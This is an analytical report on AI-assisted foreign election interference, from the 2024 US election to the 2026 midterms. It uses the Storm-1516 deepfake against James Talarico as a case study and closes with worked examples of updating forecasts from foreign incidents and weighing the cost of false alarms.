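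Americans who treated Taiwan's election as a preview would also have focused on China, but ODNI found that Russia had generated the most AI content about the US election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. An official quoted in CyberScoop's *US intel officials* explained China's caution by saying that Beijing saw "little gain in choosing between two parties" that both wanted to contain it. In Taiwan, by contrast, it wanted the DPP out of power. Taiwan's election showed what Spamouflage could do with AI, but not whether Beijing would want to do the same in a country where it had no preferred party.

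Intelligence officials had already seen AI used in elections overseas when an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told reporters in September 2024 that "this is now happening here", according to Connecticut Public (2024). That supports the idea that other countries are hit before the United States, but the official did not say that those countries were small.

### Warnings from Slovakia and Moldova

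After the fake recording in Slovakia, Bruce Schneier called it a preview of the American election, and Casey Newton expected the same in many more countries. They were broadly right, since four-fifths of the countries in the IPIE database had at least one AI incident during their 2024 elections.

The closest American match to the Slovak case came in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to stay at home. The Slovak case had been a good guide to the technique and timing. But Schneier had warned about Russia and China, and it was an American political consultant, Steve Kramer, who commissioned the calls.

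ODNI anticipated something like the Slovak recording. It listed supposed leaks of AI-generated material that looked sensitive or controversial among the methods foreign actors might use in 2024. Yet the best-known Russian fakes of that autumn were videos of supposed victims speaking to a camera, and at least one needed little or no AI. Russian actors staged the video accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, which is why ODNI cited it as an example of less sophisticated methods.

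In September 2024, ODNI judged that AI had improved and sped up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. Many people had expected far more. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", with a possible flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

The German Marshall Fund drew narrower warnings from Moldova, about hoax bomb threats at polling places and claims of fraud in late-counted votes. The first came true within weeks. On 5 November 2024 the FBI said that polling places in several states had received hoax bomb threats, many of them apparently from Russian email domains. (That does not prove who sent them, since people outside Russia can also use such addresses.)

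The second warning added less to what Americans already knew. They had heard false claims about late-counted votes from their own president in 2020. By the time ODNI released its *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), the intelligence agencies had also published a separate assessment of the foreign threats to expect after voting ended. The agencies expected foreign actors to call the results into question, and were increasingly confident that Russia was considering efforts to incite violence.

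| Warning | What happened in the United States in 2024 | Could Americans have predicted it from their own experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: China will use AI content | It did on divisive issues, but not to change the presidential result | Mostly, from Chinese campaigns in 2022 and 2023 |
| Slovakia: fake audio just before a vote | A cloned voice in New Hampshire, commissioned by an American | Partly, since voice-cloning software was already on sale |
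| Slovakia: Russia or China will interfere | Russia made the most AI content | Yes, from 2016 |
| Moldova: claims of fraud in the count | Russian operators faked a video of ballots being destroyed | Yes, from 2020 |
| Moldova: hoax bomb threats | Threats in several states, many from Russian email domains | Less easily |

All five warnings proved at least partly correct, but most of them would have been reasonable without evidence from a small country. The warning that added the most, about bomb threats, did not involve AI. Five warnings are too few to give a success rate, and these five may make such warnings look more accurate than they are, because people tend to forget the ones that come to nothing.

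### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted two videos of a man who said that James Talarico had sexually assaulted him at school in 2012. Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had taught at that school from 2011 to 2013. The account used the name of a real former pupil, Zyon Lewis. A fact-checker phoned Lewis the next day for Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Lewis said that he was not the man shown and that Talarico had never abused him. He thought someone had taken pictures from his Facebook account to make the footage.

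NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the story spread. A month-old account with few followers posted it, and a network of 15 accounts, which Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots, immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Researchers said all three had previously amplified stories attributed to Storm-1516, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other accounts then pasted these posts into replies to politicians and journalists.

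Alethea, which analyses online threats, counted about 857,000 views for one of the videos within 24 hours. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had taken down their posts. Copies were still online almost a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to the Associated Press report *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026).

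Linvill, Graphika and other researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, based partly on their style and partly on their spread by accounts that had shared the operation's earlier material. A commercial detection tool rated both videos more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Such scores can be wrong, but Graphika and Hany Farid also thought AI had probably been used. According to Linvill, Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to give them someone else's face. The evidence of a deepfake is stronger for these videos than for the one about Tim Walz, in which Farid found no sign of AI in the face.

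Almost a day after the post, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it, Jessica Brandt wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. In September, Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms.

Brandt attributes the error to a "data void", a period when people are searching for a new claim but reliable sources have not yet covered it. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no reports of the accusation from established outlets. Responsible journalism can prolong such a void. Two days later, NPR still did not name the candidate or describe the accusation, which helped avoid spreading the lie but gave chatbots no information they could use to correct it.

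Voters could not rely on chatbots to check the video, either. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves, according to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

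The closest precedent for what happened to Talarico was in the United States, where Storm-1516 falsely accused Walz in October 2024, also using the name of a real former pupil. Anyone who had studied the Walz case could have predicted most of the Talarico case without knowing anything about Moldova or Armenia.

The chatbots' part in spreading the story was newer. A few months earlier, the Social Design Agency had planned to influence AI platforms through its cloned encyclopedia for Armenia, but it had the same plan for Germany.

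### Other foreign operations in the 2026 midterms

Storm-1516's second known target was Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. A video imitated a newscast and attributed a false allegation to a former intern, using her name and photograph. She told the Associated Press that it was "completely made up". Farid called this video a "fairly low-tech fake", though he thought it probably involved some AI.

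Russian operators published fabricated reports of corruption by Democratic candidates, AI-altered videos of celebrities and posts imitating real news organisations. Other messages claimed that Democrats were turning away from Israel. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, said a classified report showed that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had supported Ukraine.

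Fewer details are public about other countries. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the same classified assessment found targeted influence efforts by China and other efforts by Iran and North Korea. Officials had told Congress in September that AI tools were allowing more groups to take part, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in news outlets. The outlets were in many countries, so the operation was not aimed specifically at the midterms.

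| Method seen in autumn 2026 | Earlier in a small country | Earlier in a large country |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser with a real person's identity | No close match | United States, 2024 |
| Imitation of a news organisation | Armenia, 2026 | France, 2017; Germany, 2022 |
| Invented journalists | No close match | United States, 2016; France, 2017 |
| False claims repeated by AI tools | Armenia, 2026 (planned) | Germany, 2026 (planned) |

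Every method in the table had already appeared outside small countries before the midterms. Brandt describes an American precedent for the invented journalists, a false persona that Russia used in 2016 to place articles on real news sites.

Linvill gave the best evidence for seeing the midterms as the next in a series of targets. He told NPR that the Russians had used the same playbook in "half a dozen other countries in the past six months throughout Europe" and that the United States was "just the next in line". The two countries that NPR named, France and Germany, are large, though some of the others may well have been small. The operation had also used the playbook against Americans two years before. Linvill's sequence shows an operation targeting elections as they come up, which is also why Siskind's September prediction that the United States would be next came true. The prediction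 was also easy to make, because Russia had spread disinformation in every American election cycle since 2016, according to Warner.

Texas has about 18 million registered voters and Ohio about 8 million, so both would count as small electorates if they were countries. An operator who wanted to practise for the 2028 presidential election could do so in a single state's midterm races, where voters speak the same language and use the same platforms as the national electorate. No published evidence shows that Storm-1516 intended this, but a state race would be a much better rehearsal than an election in Moldova.

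### Assessments after the vote

The first assessments found little sign that foreign operations had changed the results. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), published on 12 November, nine days after the vote, cited experts who thought the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that monitors online extremism and disinformation, reported that the results increased tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity.

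These are early judgements, not measurements of votes. Even if every first-day view of the Talarico video had come from a different registered voter in Texas, fewer than 5 per cent of them would have seen it. Many of the viewers must have lived elsewhere or watched it more than once. This rough upper limit excludes views of copies and people who heard the claim from a chatbot or a friend.

Storm-1516 may be trying to change what people talk about rather than how they vote. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren explain how they measured this effect for 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Volodymyr Zelensky and his wife, published over a year and a half. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with him, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". The researchers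 calculated what share of all X posts mentioning Zelensky also contained that word before and after the story came out. On average, the stories accounted for about 8 per cent of the conversation about him in the following week.

That is a large share for invented stories, but it includes posts that mocked or debunked them. The study also concerns a foreign president whom Storm-1516 had attacked for years, so the figure may not apply to a Senate candidate. Still, it suggests that measuring only the effect on votes would miss part of the operation's impact.

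### How much an incident should change a forecast

How useful an incident abroad is as a warning depends on how much more likely it is to occur if the same thing will happen at home than if it won't. Suppose American officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that a certain technique will appear in their next election, and then learn that someone has used it in a small country.

To update the forecast, they first turn the probability into odds. A chance of 60 per cent means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. They multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio:

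new odds = old odds × (chance of the sighting if the technique is coming) / (chance of the sighting if it is not)

They then convert the new odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the new odds. The figures in the table are invented to show the difference between two kinds of sighting.

| Sighting in the small country | Chance if the technique is coming | Chance if it is not | Ratio | New forecast |
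|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a deepfake | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 67% |
| A known network of accounts starts posting about American candidates | 30% | 2% | 15 | 96% |

In the first row, the new odds are 1.5 × 1.33 = 2, a probability of 2/3. The multiplier is small because deepfakes are now so common that one would probably turn up in a small country whatever was about to happen in the United States. In the second row, the odds are 1.5 × 15 = 22.5, a probability of 22.5/23.5, or about 96 per cent. A reused network is rare, but it is stronger evidence because it would seldom appear by coincidence.

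Deepfakes in three small countries are not necessarily three times as informative as a deepfake in one. If the three were independent, the officials could multiply by 1.33 three times, and their forecast would rise to 78 per cent. But if all three appeared because a company had released better software, the second and third would add almost nothing. Commentators who list incidents country by country can make a general trend look like growing evidence of a plan.

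The lack of a specific sign is not very reassuring either. Using the table's figures, officials who looked for the network and found nothing would lower their forecast of an operation only from 60 to 52 per cent, because most operations would not leave that sign.

The calculation also depends on what officials already believe. By 2026 hardly anyone doubted that Russia would try to influence the midterms. If officials had put the chance at 95 per cent, even the strong sign would have raised it only to 99.7 per cent. Foreign incidents are more useful for answering narrower questions, such as which accounts will spread the next story and what it will look like.

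The Talarico case shows how such information could help. The account that posted the videos was new, so no earlier list could have contained it. Researchers already knew of the large accounts, but those did not post until about 12 hours after the bots. A platform that found the post by watching the bots could have acted before most people saw it. NPR does not say whether anyone had identified the 15 bots beforehand, or in which countries the three large accounts had spread earlier Storm-1516 stories. If they had spread them in American campaigns, the useful warning again came from the United States.

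DFRLab's investigation in Armenia produced details that platforms in other countries can search for, such as account names, image file names and a page template. They cannot do this with a warning that "deepfakes are coming". Larger democracies can also warn smaller ones. Storm-1516 reused web addresses from its fake French local news sites against Armenia, so a list compiled in France could have helped there.

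Indicators go out of date, though. The Armenian-language sites dropped their unusual file names before the election. A list that reaches another government or a platform after six months may no longer help with detection.

The Clemson method suggests a longer-lasting indicator. Monitors could look for any unusual word that suddenly appears in many posts about a candidate, without knowing which accounts started it. A person would still need to check the cause, since real news produces the same pattern.

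### Who receives the warnings

In 2024 American agencies issued many public statements about foreign threats, sometimes more than one a week. On 22 October they blamed Russian actors for fabricated accusations against Walz, six days after the most widely seen video appeared. ODNI said this judgement relied partly on newly available intelligence, which private researchers would not have had.

The government has since closed or cut several units that did this work. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation that April, and in August ODNI announced it would scale back its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had led during the 2024 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* concludes that the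 second Trump administration has rolled back many of the measures that the previous three administrations introduced.

The effect on public warnings was clear in 2026. An assessment of threats to the midterms was due in Congress in May but arrived around September. Officials then said they would write two more classified reports before the vote and publish no further declassified information or warnings, according to Matishak. Himes got officials to promise to keep his committee informed, and he called for the public to be told more. CISA, the federal agency that protects election systems, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the videos of Talarico and Brown. In earlier elections, CISA had publicly identified some videos as Russian.

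Private and university researchers filled much of the gap. They linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516 within about three days, faster than the government had acted on the Walz video. The cuts may still have mattered, because researchers can see public posts but can't intercept an operator's messages or order a company to hand over payment records. They also rely on journalists to reach voters, whereas a government statement is news in itself.

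France has used a foreign case more deliberately. In February 2025, two months after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election, VIGINUM published a study of the lessons for France. The study focused on coordinated posting to make TikTok's recommendation system promote a candidate, and on the use of influencers who might not know whom they were helping. VIGINUM warned that someone could use similar methods in France.

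This was a sensible way to learn from Romania, because French officials can look for coordinated comments and undeclared payments whether Moscow, a Romanian party or both organised the original campaign. But they can learn little about AI from the case, and it would not be a good basis for predicting what Russia will do.

France will elect a president in spring 2027. The foreign interference that VIGINUM detected around the French municipal elections of March 2026 is better evidence of what to expect than the incidents in Moldova and Armenia. Those incidents can still add technical details about the operators, especially Storm-1516, which was active in all three countries.

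European governments have official channels for sharing such details. In 2019 the EU set up a Rapid Alert System for member states and EU institutions to share information about disinformation campaigns, and the G7 has its own mechanism. Some of the countries that attract most interference, such as Moldova, are not EU members and depend on partnerships with the EU rather than full membership of its systems. Alerts are most useful when they include addresses, account names and files that recipients can check, because most European governments already know that Russia is active.

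### The cost of false alarms

Warning voters about deepfakes can do harm even if everyone involved acts in good faith. In two survey experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to think real videos were fake. That doubt would help a politician caught misbehaving on camera, because supporters could more easily dismiss genuine footage.

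False alarms about foreign powers can damage confidence in elections in a similar way. In a televised address in the summer of 2026, President Trump said that China might have carried out "the largest compromise of election data in history" by acquiring 220 million voter files. But Matishak points out that such data are publicly accessible in all 50 states, and Trump gave no evidence that anyone had miscounted votes. The Council on Foreign Relations uses the term "perception hacking" for foreign attempts to make people doubt an election, including by promoting stories of interference that never happened. An exaggerated warning from a country's own leaders can create the same doubt without any effort by the foreign power.

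Officials therefore need to decide how sure they should be before they warn the public. If C is the harm that a false alarm would do and B is the harm that a correct warning would prevent, a warning is worthwhile when its probability of being correct is above:

C / (C + B)

The threshold is 20 per cent if a false alarm does a quarter as much harm as a correct warning prevents, and 75 per cent if it does three times as much. In the earlier example, the general sighting of a deepfake produced a forecast of 67 per cent, which would pass only the first threshold. The reused network produced a forecast of 96 per cent, which would pass both. About 33 of every 100 warnings based on the general sighting would be false, compared with about 4 of every 100 based on the reused network.

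Nobody has measured C and B for a real election, and both depend on who is warned. Telling a platform's investigators about 15 suspicious accounts does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, because voters never hear about it. Telling a whole country to distrust what it sees and hears, as the Slovak police did in their general warning about AI fakes in 2023, does far more harm and gives people nothing specific to look for.
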